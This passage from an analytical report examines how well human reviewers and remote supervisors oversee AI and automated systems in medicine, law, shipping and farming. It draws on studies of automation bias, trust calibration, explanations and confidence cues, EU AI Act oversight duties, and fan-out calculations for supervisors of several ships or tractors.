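Students using the software were slightly more accurate than the software alone on six of the seven requirements, even though the software was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven. Emanuel's argument implies that the students should have made the results worse. When judging whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt, for example, students alone were 86% accurate, the software 94%, and students using the software 95%. The improvements over the software alone were small enough that they could be due to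 chance. Still, they suggest that a less accurate reviewer can improve the results when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

The quoted passages probably helped because the students could compare them with the original documents. Similarly, a lawyer can expose an invented court case by looking it up in a database. A doctor in Utah who sees only the chatbot's summary can't do that kind of check.

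Extra evidence can also mislead reviewers. The British readers could compare each scan with the woman's earlier ones, which Google's software doesn't analyse. Earlier scans were available for three-quarters of the 93 correct recalls they overturned, and the researchers suspect that some cancers looked harmless because they hadn't changed.

Human reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the machine. Two radiologists trained in the same way may overlook the same faint shadow, while software may detect it but mistake an old scar for a tumour. A manager choosing reviewers should therefore consider what kinds of mistakes they make, as well as how accurate they are. A second AI system trained on similar data could make the same mistakes as the first.

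### What European law expects of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

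The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that helps judges research facts and apply the law, and similar software in arbitration. A European court that adopted a tool like the one in Los Angeles would probably have to comply. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

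Article 14 rightly requires more than a signature, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The Lahore physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically and had full authority to ignore it, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. An organisation could meet the article's requirements for awareness and authority without knowing whether its reviewers improve the results.

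The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and migration. The second check may still miss an error, because both people may be looking at the same misleading match.

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could measure *r* and *f* in ordinary work by saving each output before the reviewer sees it, then comparing it with the version the reviewer approves. Separate experts would judge both versions without knowing which was which. Patients and clients would still receive only reviewed work.

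Those experts would need better evidence than the reviewer had, such as a separate interview with the patient for a prescription renewal, or the original documents and any court outcome for a debt claim. They would also have to examine cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, because those cases would include any errors the two share. To keep the cost down, they could check every disagreement but only a random sample of the agreements.

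The study would have to be large, because a machine that errs 1% of the time produces only 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. If reviewers corrected about half of them, the estimate of *r* would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Planting a few extra errors among routine cases would give a more precise figure, but someone would have to remove them before they reached a patient or client.

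The experiment should also run for months with a normal workload, since a doctor who catches an error in the first hour may miss the same error after a thousand correct renewals. The researchers should decide beforehand how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Otherwise, as with the British breast scans, the same results could support either keeping the reviewers or removing them.

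## Can people learn when to rely on the machine?

Reviewers rarely have time to check every output closely, so it would help them to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Much of the research on whether people can learn this builds on Lee and See's account of what trust in a machine is based on and how well that trust can match the machine's abilities.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three bases for trust. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that job. A farmer may trust a driverless tractor because it stopped for every obstacle last season, because its cameras and lidar are suited to the field, or because the maker designed it for tillage.

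Trust that rests on only one kind of knowledge can be fragile. A farmer who knows only the tractor's record may give up on it after three pointless stops in an afternoon. A farmer who also knows that dust reflects laser pulses will understand why it stopped and expect more stops in dry weather.

Lee and See distinguish calibration, the overall match between trust and the machine's capabilities, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when those capabilities change. Specificity is whether a person trusts some of the machine's functions more than others, and trusts it more at some moments than at others. A farmer whose trust is about right on average over the year, but hardly drops in a dust storm, has poor resolution.

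Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, so hiring suspicious people isn't an obvious solution. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting what people do. The simplest count is how often people follow the machine's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have linked this count to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. It is a poor measure of either, because someone who accepts 94% of a machine's answers may have rejected the incorrect ones or a random 6%.

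A better way to measure reliance is to have people answer, see the machine's advice, and answer again. Researchers can then count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured reliance in this stricter sense. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about doctors or ships' officers.

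### What knowing when to rely is worth

Suppose 10% of cases are unusual, a machine is right on 98% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and a person is right on 85% of both. The machine alone is right on 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2% of cases. A person who relies on the machine only for routine cases is right on 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 85% = 96.7%.

The gain of 2.5 points depends on recognising the unusual cases. If the person takes over a share *u* of the unusual cases and a share *q* of the routine ones, the percentage of right answers is

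94.2 + 2.5*u* − 11.7*q*

Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart takes over the same share of each, and accuracy falls with every extra case they take over. Accuracy is higher than the machine's alone only if *u* is more than about 4.7 times *q*.

| Unusual cases the person takes over | Routine cases the person takes over | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.2% |
| All | None | 96.7% |
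| 50% | 5% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 93.3% |
| All | All | 85.0% |

A person who knows that the machine is right 94.2% of the time, and that they are right 85% of the time, has good reason to accept every answer. To do better than the machine alone, they need some sign that the case at hand is unusual, which its overall accuracy can't provide.

### Explanations

People might be able to judge when to rely on a machine from its explanation, which could reveal weak reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 members of the public, who had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them.

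When the AI gave only its answer and a confidence level, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the answer was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. When a language model added a written explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

On those figures, adding an explanation raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. It would therefore help on the routine cases in the worked example and make almost no difference on the unusual ones. But even when average accuracy rises, some people, who may include people with a melanoma, abandon a correct answer because of a fluent explanation.

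The same researchers asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. However, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The comparison with medical students is more convincing evidence for the role of expertise, because the students did the same task and deferred to the AI more often. The written explanations did help the doctors match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

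The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit.

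The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, not with the brief answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30% of cases with the reasoning, 25% to 31% with the brief answer, and 63% to 80% with the list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which explains some of the gain, though an advantage remained after statistical adjustment.

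Explanations may also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, but they were more confident after reading the explanation. They would have done better to follow the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that explanations are more useful when they show where and why the AI might fail.

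### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who answers before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. Xu and colleagues varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, and found no difference in final accuracy for doctors or the public. But among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first.

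In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians also did about equally well whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's opinion. When those who had answered first then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all the drops were a single point, so the gains seem to outweigh the losses, although the scores don't measure harm to patients.

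People who answer before seeing the machine's advice may still not know when to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. That helps if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it makes them less likely to correct their mistakes.

Recording a reviewer's first answer also lets a hospital or law firm measure over-reliance and under-reliance in ordinary work. But the reviewer has to do the whole task. A solicitor who must draft a claim before reading the software's draft saves no time, so this approach suits quick judgements or a sample of longer ones.

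### Traffic lights from three models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026, tested a possible remedy. It was run by the Lahore team whose AI-trained physicians had scored lower with flawed advice. The team randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in AI, to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

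One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, with a coloured light. The software calculated this rating by averaging the confidence scores that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) generated for the recommendation.

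Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three were at 100%. A safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The main outcome was a percentage score covering the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 (P = 0.016). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the cues may recover roughly half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of the software.

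The result is encouraging because the physicians needed only a glance at the cues. But the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. A score averaged over six cases also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. The physicians worked in one supervised session of about 75 minutes, and the advice was wrong in half the cases. If errors are as rare in a clinic as they should be, most red and orange lights might be false alarms that doctors learn to ignore.

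Averaging the models' ratings can also hide disagreement between them. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 70% produce an orange light, just as three ratings of 90% would, because both sets average 90%. But a low rating from one model may be the best available sign that a case is unusual.

### When the cue is wrong

The lights work only if the three models detect the error. They may detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors a language model makes by itself, because they may be prone to the same mistakes as that model. One of the three raters had also written the recommendations. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the doctor sees a green light on a case that needs checking.

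Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of misleading confidence figures on 126 people who had to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. That group's rate of accepting wrong advice was 41%, compared with 28% for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence was accurate, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

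A hospital can test a machine's confidence figures before relying on them by checking whether about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. It should do this separately for unusual kinds of case. In the worked example, a machine that reported 94% confidence in every answer would pass the test overall, but that figure would be far too high for the unusual cases and wouldn't help the hospital identify them.

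### Learning from the machine's failures

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate about itself, and let them practise with immediate feedback. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they accepted less wrong advice. But they also rejected more of the right advice, and overall they did no better. The warning about the AI's confidence figure had also lowered their trust in its answers, which were as good as before. This was a failure of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

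People can learn to correct a misleading figure under simpler conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers model the learning with the formula

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* · log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

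where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The term *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. After each answer they adjust both terms in proportion to how wrong their estimate was. On average people began with *b* at about 0.6, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. An overconfident AI teaches them to lower *b*.

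One group used an AI that was right more often when it stated low confidence. To use it well, people had to make *w* negative, and 44% failed to learn this, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem to adjust fairly easily to stated confidence that is too high or too low, but many can't adjust when it is reversed.

The experiment took about nine minutes, and its participants learned the correct answer after each response, but a doctor who renews a prescription may not learn for months whether it was a mistake. Experience can also mislead. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over the evidence in front of them, even when the treatment they were judging had no effect.

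Planted errors could supply some of the missing feedback. Airport security systems already add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notify the screener that they were fake. A law firm could occasionally put a wrong due date in a draft claim, then reveal the error after the solicitor had signed or corrected the draft but before anything went out.

Planting errors should help most if they resemble the machine's real ones. If the software seldom gets dates wrong but often misreads a customer's excuse, planting wrong dates will train solicitors to check the wrong thing. Planting too many errors may also make solicitors distrust good drafts, since adding ten to 1,000 drafts that already contain ten doubles the error rate they see. The case for using planted errors as training rests mostly on experiments like Li and Steyvers's, so a firm that tries them should also count how many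 sound drafts its solicitors change.

### Patients and people without lawyers

Members of the public often can't judge an answer even when it is in front of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than those without them.

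People didn't always give the model all the relevant information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually along with wrong ones, and people were barely better than chance at choosing between them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Doctronic's chatbot avoids part of the problem by asking a set list of questions, but a patient still can't tell whether its decision is sound.

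Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people who arrive at an appointment already convinced by a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the real cause and also persuade them that the chatbot was wrong.

Someone who goes to court without a lawyer is in a similar position. They may not notice that a case they cite does not support their argument, and they usually bring only one claim, so they cannot learn from experience when the software is reliable. They have to trust it indirectly, as in Lee and See's example of the public trusting engineers because engineers are trained and regulated. Narrow operating limits, such as the ban on Garfield proposing case law, protect these users better than a confidence score does.

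### People who never chose the machine

Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust. Bystanders are normally in this position. A vineyard picker and a trawler skipper, for example, depend on machines that somebody else bought, and the picker may have to work one row away from a tractor they distrust.

Bystanders also have little to base their trust on. They see no confidence figure and get no training unless an employer provides it. They learn about the machine by watching it and from what Lee and See call reputation and gossip. A picker who has seen the tractor stop for people fifty times may reasonably expect it to stop again, without knowing that dust now covers a camera. The trawler's skipper may not know whether software or an officer is steering the cargo ship, and so can't judge whether a radio call will get an answer.

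A light on the tractor showing when its detectors are working would help, as would a signal showing other crews who is in control of a ship. But a worker crouching in the field may not be looking at the light, so the maker should design the machine to be safe around people who trust it too much, and test it with people who do.

### Evidence that would last beyond the first week

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people use a system. It also describes a field study of logistics professionals whose trust grew over time although they recognised the AI's imperfections. Growing trust may be a sensible response to a good system. A three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), found more worrying signs that people were drifting towards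 over-reliance on AI in complex technical tasks.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares three ways to study such changes. Controlled trials can establish causes, but participants drop out. Field studies follow real use but can't establish causes. Simulated users are cheap, but when Bean and colleagues tried them in their medical scenarios, the simulated users did better than real people and only weakly predicted real people's results.

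A convincing study would randomly assign whole clinics or legal teams to work with or without a cue, and follow them for at least a year. On a random sample of cases, staff would record their own answer before seeing the machine's. Independent experts would judge both answers, and the researchers would calculate *u* and *q* after a month, six months and a year. A fall in *u* while *q* stayed low would mean that staff were starting to rely on the machine too much, while a rise in *q* would mean that they were taking back work the machine did better.

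The study should also continue through at least one software update. Suppose an update raises the machine's accuracy on unusual cases from 60% to 90%. The machine alone would then be right 97.2% of the time. A person who had correctly learned to take over every unusual case before the update, and still did so afterward, would lower that to 96.7%.

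## Can one person supervise machines from a distance?

The remote supervisor of a ship or tractor has to make decisions while it is moving, using only what its sensors send, and may be responsible for several other machines, whereas a doctor or solicitor who doubts a machine's answer can usually set the case aside and look into it.

### What the screens leave out

People aboard a ship learn a good deal without looking for it. Engineers told Man and Persson (2026) that they notice a strange sound or the smell of burning insulation before a fault is serious enough to set off an alarm. Navigators feel the ship move in a swell and judge other vessels' courses by eye. Man and Persson, who work for the engineering company ABB, based *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* on visits, observations and interviews involving 44 maritime professionals,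 mostly in Nordic ferry services.

An operator ashore has to piece together the ship's situation from displays. One remote operations centre that Man and Persson visited had up to 13 screens at each workstation. A camera shows only what is in front of it. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that someone driving a robot through its front camera has to remember what is beside and behind the robot, or search again each time they switch from another robot.

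Microphones and wider camera views can give remote operators some of the information they lack. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a Norwegian workstation whose designers hope it will make operators feel connected to a ship kilometres away. Reliable equipment isn't enough, though, because human perception has limits. These limits caused problems in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (2018), in which six people supervised simulated crewless cargo ships from an adapted ship's bridge system.

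Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) criticise the standard levels of driving automation for ignoring drivers who aren't in the vehicle. They want the levels to include remote operators so that regulators can set requirements for the operators' training and equipment.

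### Delay and dropped links

A ship at 12 knots moves about six metres in a second. In open water, an officer ashore can easily allow for a one-second delay in the picture. Beside a quay, the officer may order a correction for a swing that has already stopped, and then have to undo it. Specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. This is expert opinion, and the limit probably depends on the ship and the space around it.

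Officers in Japan's MEGURI 2040 project have worked with much longer delays. Kato (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, describes a simulated remote operations centre where 16 officers, working in pairs, avoided other vessels and handled a ship with delayed communications. The diagram of the set-up shows a delay of 30 seconds, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about 185 metres. The researchers asked the officers which skills the work requires but didn't report how well they steered, so the results can't establish a safe limit for delay.

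Sometimes the link fails altogether, as it did during one of Man and Persson's visits. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* describes an exercise that combined a lost link with a person overboard, a fire and an evacuation. Professional rescuers took part, and the researchers found problems with coordination, communication and physical access to the ferry. An operator who loses the link in such an emergency can't tell the rescuers what is happening on board.

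### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Suppose a machine works acceptably for a time *NT* after its last instruction (its neglect time), and each intervention takes a time *IE* (the interaction effort). The machine then needs its supervisor for a share *IE* / (*NT* + *IE*) of the time. Fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into one person's working time:

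fan-out = (*NT* + *IE*) / *IE* = *NT* / *IE* + 1

If a tractor runs for 20 minutes unattended and each intervention takes four minutes, one person can supervise up to six tractors. After attending to the first, the supervisor spends four minutes on each of the other five and returns to the first as its 20 minutes run out.

This schedule has no slack, and it works only if the tractors need help one after another. In practice, calls may overlap. Suppose instead that they come at random, still after an average of 20 minutes' running, and that interventions vary in length but average four minutes. A standard queueing calculation then gives these waits:

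| Machines per supervisor | Average wait for attention | Calls that wait more than two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 21% |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 33% |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 58% |

The waits would be longer if one cause, such as fog, affected several machines together.

The four minutes may also be too low. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do, and giving the instruction. They think understanding each new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the machines are. If the four minutes cover only the other steps, and understanding takes three more, fan-out drops from six to just under four, even if no calls overlap.

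Adding machines also makes each intervention harder, because the supervisor has more to search through and remember. Software can choose which machine to show next, but the supervisor then has to work out why. The software may also keep returning to a robot with a broken wheel that would be better abandoned. Man and Persson's interviewees worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator switches ships but still assumes what was true of the previous one, such as that the battery is full or that the ferry ahead will give way.

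In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot that meets an obstacle stops and waits, so a slow response only causes a delay, but a ship usually keeps moving. If a ship's software raised the alarm two minutes before a collision, the last column of the table would show how often the supervisor was still busy elsewhere when it happened.

### Long quiet watches

The fan-out formula assumes that the supervisor notices when a machine needs help. During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more signals as their watches went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test to find out why. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour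 and more than a quarter after that.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display is based on this kind of research. An alarm helps with problems that the software detects, so the loss of attention matters most for problems the software misses, such as a trawler that it has classified as an ordinary ship.

Ferry crossings of 10 to 30 minutes on a fixed route are repetitive enough to make a person monitoring them remotely lose focus. Participants in Man and Persson's study often mentioned wandering minds and declining vigilance as risks of remote monitoring, but the researchers didn't measure either.

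Giving a bored supervisor more ships would keep them busier but leave less time for each ship in an emergency. Quiet periods are therefore a poor guide to how many ships one person can supervise.

### Experiments on taking control of a ship

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested several of these factors together. Their 32 participants, either gamers or navigators, watched one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes. Each then dealt with two critical events. The software detected the first and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, and some had software that helped them decide what to do.

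People did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had less time, and when they didn't have the decision software. The longer watch affected how bored they were but made little difference to their performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

The small effect of boredom is somewhat reassuring, but 30 minutes is much shorter than a working shift, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. The result for three vessels is more worrying because companies are planning for at least that many. One ferry operator told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six vessels.

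Murai (2026), in another part of the *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, reports a more encouraging result. An experienced captain monitored four vessels using recorded voyages, while sensors tracked the captain's eyes and heart. Where the captain looked depended on how crowded the water was, but mental workload stayed stable. However, the captain could only watch the recorded ships, not steer them, and workload is likely to rise when a ship needs help.

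In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running itself until the call comes. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Nine said five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. More experienced captains didn't report shorter times.

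In the most stressful cases they remembered, the captains had an average of 8.1 minutes to act. With the invented figures in the table, the supervisor of six ships would take an average of 5.7 minutes to become free. If understanding the problem took another 2.9 minutes, the total would be 8.6 minutes, which is longer than the captains had on average.

This comparison is rough. The captains relied on memory, and their times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk doesn't have to make. But an operator ashore can't look out of the window or question the officer who was on watch. Still, the captains' figures make it hard to believe that 20 or even 60 seconds is enough for someone who has been concentrating on another ship.

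Some plans go well beyond this evidence. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a sea trial in which five people overrode a research vessel. It also reports interviews with experts about a scenario in which one captain ashore is responsible for ten ferries. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction* (2025), a review of research on remote ship operation, found that research on the human role and the practical use of that research both lag behind the technology.

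### Three ships and one engineer

Massterly's trial with *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* seems to show that one person can supervise three ships from shore, but it has moved only the chief engineer's job there. Kongsberg points out that chief engineers already spend much of their time on board monitoring automated systems. According to SINTEF, the three ships now sail without a chief engineer, and the next goals are to move the navigator ashore and then the captain.

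A good record with engineers therefore won't justify giving each navigator the same number of ships. An engineer may have time to finish with another ship before dealing with a slowly overheating motor, but a navigator has to respond to a collision course immediately. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first three-ship shift, also told WorkBoat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The operator of a crewless ship would have nobody on board to ask about a strange noise or smell.

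Shipping operators face considerable pressure to have each person supervise more vessels. One operator told Man and Persson that crews account for an estimated 50% to 60% of operating costs on short routes. Its business case depended largely on cutting those costs, so rules that keep crews aboard undermine it.

### Several tractors at once

Overlapping calls are less dangerous on a farm because a tractor can usually wait safely. With the same invented figures, each of six tractors would run for 20 minutes, wait 5.7 minutes for the supervisor and then need four minutes of the supervisor's time. Together they would do as much work as about four tractors running continuously, compared with five if none had to wait. The farmer can decide whether the sixth machine is worth buying, much as a factory manager decides how many looms one mechanic should look after.

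This reasoning holds only if the tractor reliably stops for people. A supervisor watching six small pictures is unlikely to spot a crouching worker whom the software has missed, so supervision does little to make up for weak detection. The ship experiments don't show how many tractors one person can watch, because they tested whether people could take control of a vessel in time, and a farmer seldom needs to take control of a stopped tractor quickly.

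On a farm, the dangerous decision is to restart a stopped tractor. A supervisor with five other stopped tractors to check may only glance at the picture the tractor sends, mistake a worker's jacket for a tarpaulin, and restart the tractor. A study of farm supervisors should therefore measure how often they restart a tractor when the picture shows a person, and whether this happens more often as the number of tractors rises.

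### Ways to make the job possible

Earlier alerts give the supervisor more time. In Kato's simulator, the navigation software switches out of full autonomy if another vessel is due within 12 minutes to pass less than 0.7 nautical miles ahead or 0.2 on any other side. In the crossing encounter between the cargo ship and the eastbound vessel, that rule would alert the officer eight minutes after the ships were four miles from the crossing point. Twelve minutes is long enough for most of the captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey.

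But many vessels that are 12 minutes from a collision will turn in time without anyone's help. Earlier alerts therefore mean more unnecessary ones, and ships already have plenty. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a power failure could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Grouping alarms that share a cause would help the supervisor more than adding another screen.

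The alert should also come with a summary. In their most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains found the junior officer's handover fully effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An officer can explain that the trawler hasn't answered the radio and that the engine is slow to respond, while a typical alarm gives one reading. The summary should show what has gone wrong, what the software is set to do and how many minutes remain. It should also let the operator inspect the radar picture, since the software's assessment may be wrong.

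A safe stopped state removes much of the urgency, so it's worth designing a machine around one. A ship that can't stop safely may still be able to slow down before the situation becomes critical. Olsen and Goodrich observe that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, though it gets less done. Similarly, a ship that slows early in open water gives its supervisor more time, but it can't do this in a crossing encounter where it has to hold its course and speed.

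The number of machines a remote operator or team may supervise should depend on where the machines are. Kondo (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, sets out a scheme in which the remote team may watch three or four ships in open sea with no other vessels nearby, but fewer in busier waters. The scheme does not yet specify the distances that define "nearby". Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, also expects one operator to oversee several ships mainly on long ocean passages.

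Under Kondo's plan, two people supervise four crewless ships, but in an emergency the same four ships need four people. One member of the pair monitors and assists, while the other, who is more senior, decides when and how to avoid other vessels. If one ship needs help, both concentrate on it, and a different pair immediately takes over the other three. If the second pair already had four ships of their own, they would now have seven.

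Companies could save money by sharing standby staff among many ships, if emergencies rarely happen at the same time. One centre that Man and Persson visited already relies on a backup operator to watch the rest of the fleet when a colleague is busy, but participants thought this might be less reliable with more ships.

Rotating supervisors deals with tiredness, as Mackworth found that alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented the decline in detection. But each new supervisor needs time to take over. One who takes three minutes to understand each of four ships needs 12 minutes before taking charge. The outgoing supervisor should stay until then, and a centre with two people on duty shouldn't replace both at once.

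These measures cost money, so an employer may be tempted to rely on the supervisor's diligence instead. Researchers on a University of York project that ran shadow trials with maritime practitioners warned that operators ashore could be unfairly blamed when automation fails. An operator could easily be blamed for missing an alarm on one ship while dealing with another, even though the company chose how many ships to assign.

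### A trial that would justify a staffing ratio

A company that wants one navigator ashore to supervise three crewless ships on a particular route should first test the arrangement in a simulator. It should recruit navigators like those it will employ and assign each at random to one, two, three or four ships. They should work full shifts, including nights, with the screens, link delays and standby staff they would have in service. If the company plans to have five supervisors share one standby navigator, the trial should use the same ratio.

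Most of each shift should be uneventful. The researchers would add rare emergencies at times the navigators couldn't predict. These would include two emergencies at once, a lost link, and a vessel that the software had misidentified without raising an alarm. For each emergency, they would record the time until the navigator took a suitable action, the time available, and how close the ships came. They should also count unnecessary interventions, because a navigator who overrides a sound manoeuvre can create a danger.

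A trial of remote navigators should compare them with officers on an ordinary ship's bridge who face the same emergencies. The regulator should decide beforehand how much worse, if at all, the remote navigators may perform. The trial needs many tests, because even if navigators handled all of 300 independent emergencies in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Testing a hundred navigators on three emergencies each would provide better evidence than testing three navigators on a hundred each, because those three would soon learn what to expect.

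The next stage would take place at sea. Crews would still be aboard but would help the navigator ashore only if safety required it. The ship would log when the crew noticed each problem and when the navigator did. Every case in which the crew had to step in first would count as evidence against the ratio, even if nothing went wrong.

Approval should apply only to the route, traffic, weather and software that the company tested. A navigator who can supervise three ships in open water may be able to manage only one in a crowded strait, so the centre would need enough staff for times when all three ships are in the strait at once.

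## Do people keep the skills that oversight needs?

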